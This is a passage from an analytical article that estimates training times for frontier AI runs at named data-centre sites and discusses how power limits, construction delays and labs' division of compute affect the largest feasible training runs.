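Training time = operations ÷ (H100e × 10¹⁵ per second × utilization)

The 10¹⁵ is the H100's approximate peak speed on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit speed. Dean assumes a utilization of 40%, the share of that peak a training run actually reaches. With these values, a run of 10²⁸ operations would take:

| Site | Compute | Training time |
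|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, November 2026 | 770,000 H100e | 376 days |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1,475,000 H100e | 196 days |
| Hyperion, projected for January 2028 | 3.7 million H100e | 78 days |

Suppose Meta, which owns Prometheus and Hyperion, wanted to do this run. If Hyperion opened on 1 January 2028, the run could finish there around 19 March. If the campus opened six months late, the run would finish in mid-September. But if Meta started the run at Prometheus on 1 January 2027, it could finish by mid-January 2028, earlier than at Hyperion even if Hyperion opened on time.

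When a data center is finished late, the training run isn't always delayed by as much. The company can use an existing site for longer, but then that site can't be used for other work and the researchers have to settle the model's design a year earlier. It can also divide the run between sites or rent capacity elsewhere. Construction limits the date more tightly when the run is so large that no existing site could finish it in a reasonable time.

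That may happen before 2030 if the trend in training runs continues. The largest campus in Epoch AI's *Frontier data center power* will have 2,263 MW of IT power in May 2028, or about 2.7 GW of facility power. A training run drawing 4 GW would need one and a half campuses of that size, and one drawing 16 GW would need six. Pilz and colleagues thought companies could probably obtain the 2 million chips and $200 billion for the supercomputer they projected for 2030, but finding 9 GW for it at one location is a harder problem.

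The largest training runs so far have used only a small part of their developers' computing capacity. According to Patel, Anthropic's initial training of its Mythos model used less than 200 MW for about two months, while the company had access to around 2 GW. At 754 to 1,210 H100e per megawatt, that run would amount to at most 3 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

Most of the remaining power goes to other work. Patel estimates that AI labs have used about 50% of their compute for research, such as testing new designs and data, 10% for developing the final models and 40% for serving users. Adding more power to a single training run is also difficult because companies have to coordinate chips across clusters. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting tasks, more attempts don't necessarily produce a better model.

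Dean expected training runs to take a much larger share of compute. In the AI 2027 forecast, the leading company devotes 40% of its compute to training runs through 2026, enough for a run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations between July 2025 and February 2026. About half of that is initial training, which is still four to six times the estimate for Mythos. Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI, which explains some of the difference, but how the company divides its compute also matters, so a forecast can be right about the world's chips and still predict training runs that are several times too large.

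Dean expected training runs' share of compute to fall to 20% by late 2027 as experiments took more, while Patel thinks training's share may rise as AI systems do more of the research.

Suppose one company has a tenth of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2030. The table shows how much of the company's power the smallest and largest runs in Epoch's range would use.

| Construction from 2027 | Company's power | Share for a 4 GW run | Share for a 16 GW run |
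|---|---|---|---|
| On schedule | 37.5 GW | 11% | 43% |
| All capacity opens a year late | 27.5 GW | 15% | 58% |
| At most 30 GW a year | 18 GW | 22% | 89% |

The smaller run remains possible in every case if the company has enough power in one place or can connect its sites. Slow construction would mainly reduce the power left for experiments and customers. The larger run would take most of the company's power after a one-year delay and almost all of it under the 30 GW cap, so the company would probably postpone the run or make it smaller.
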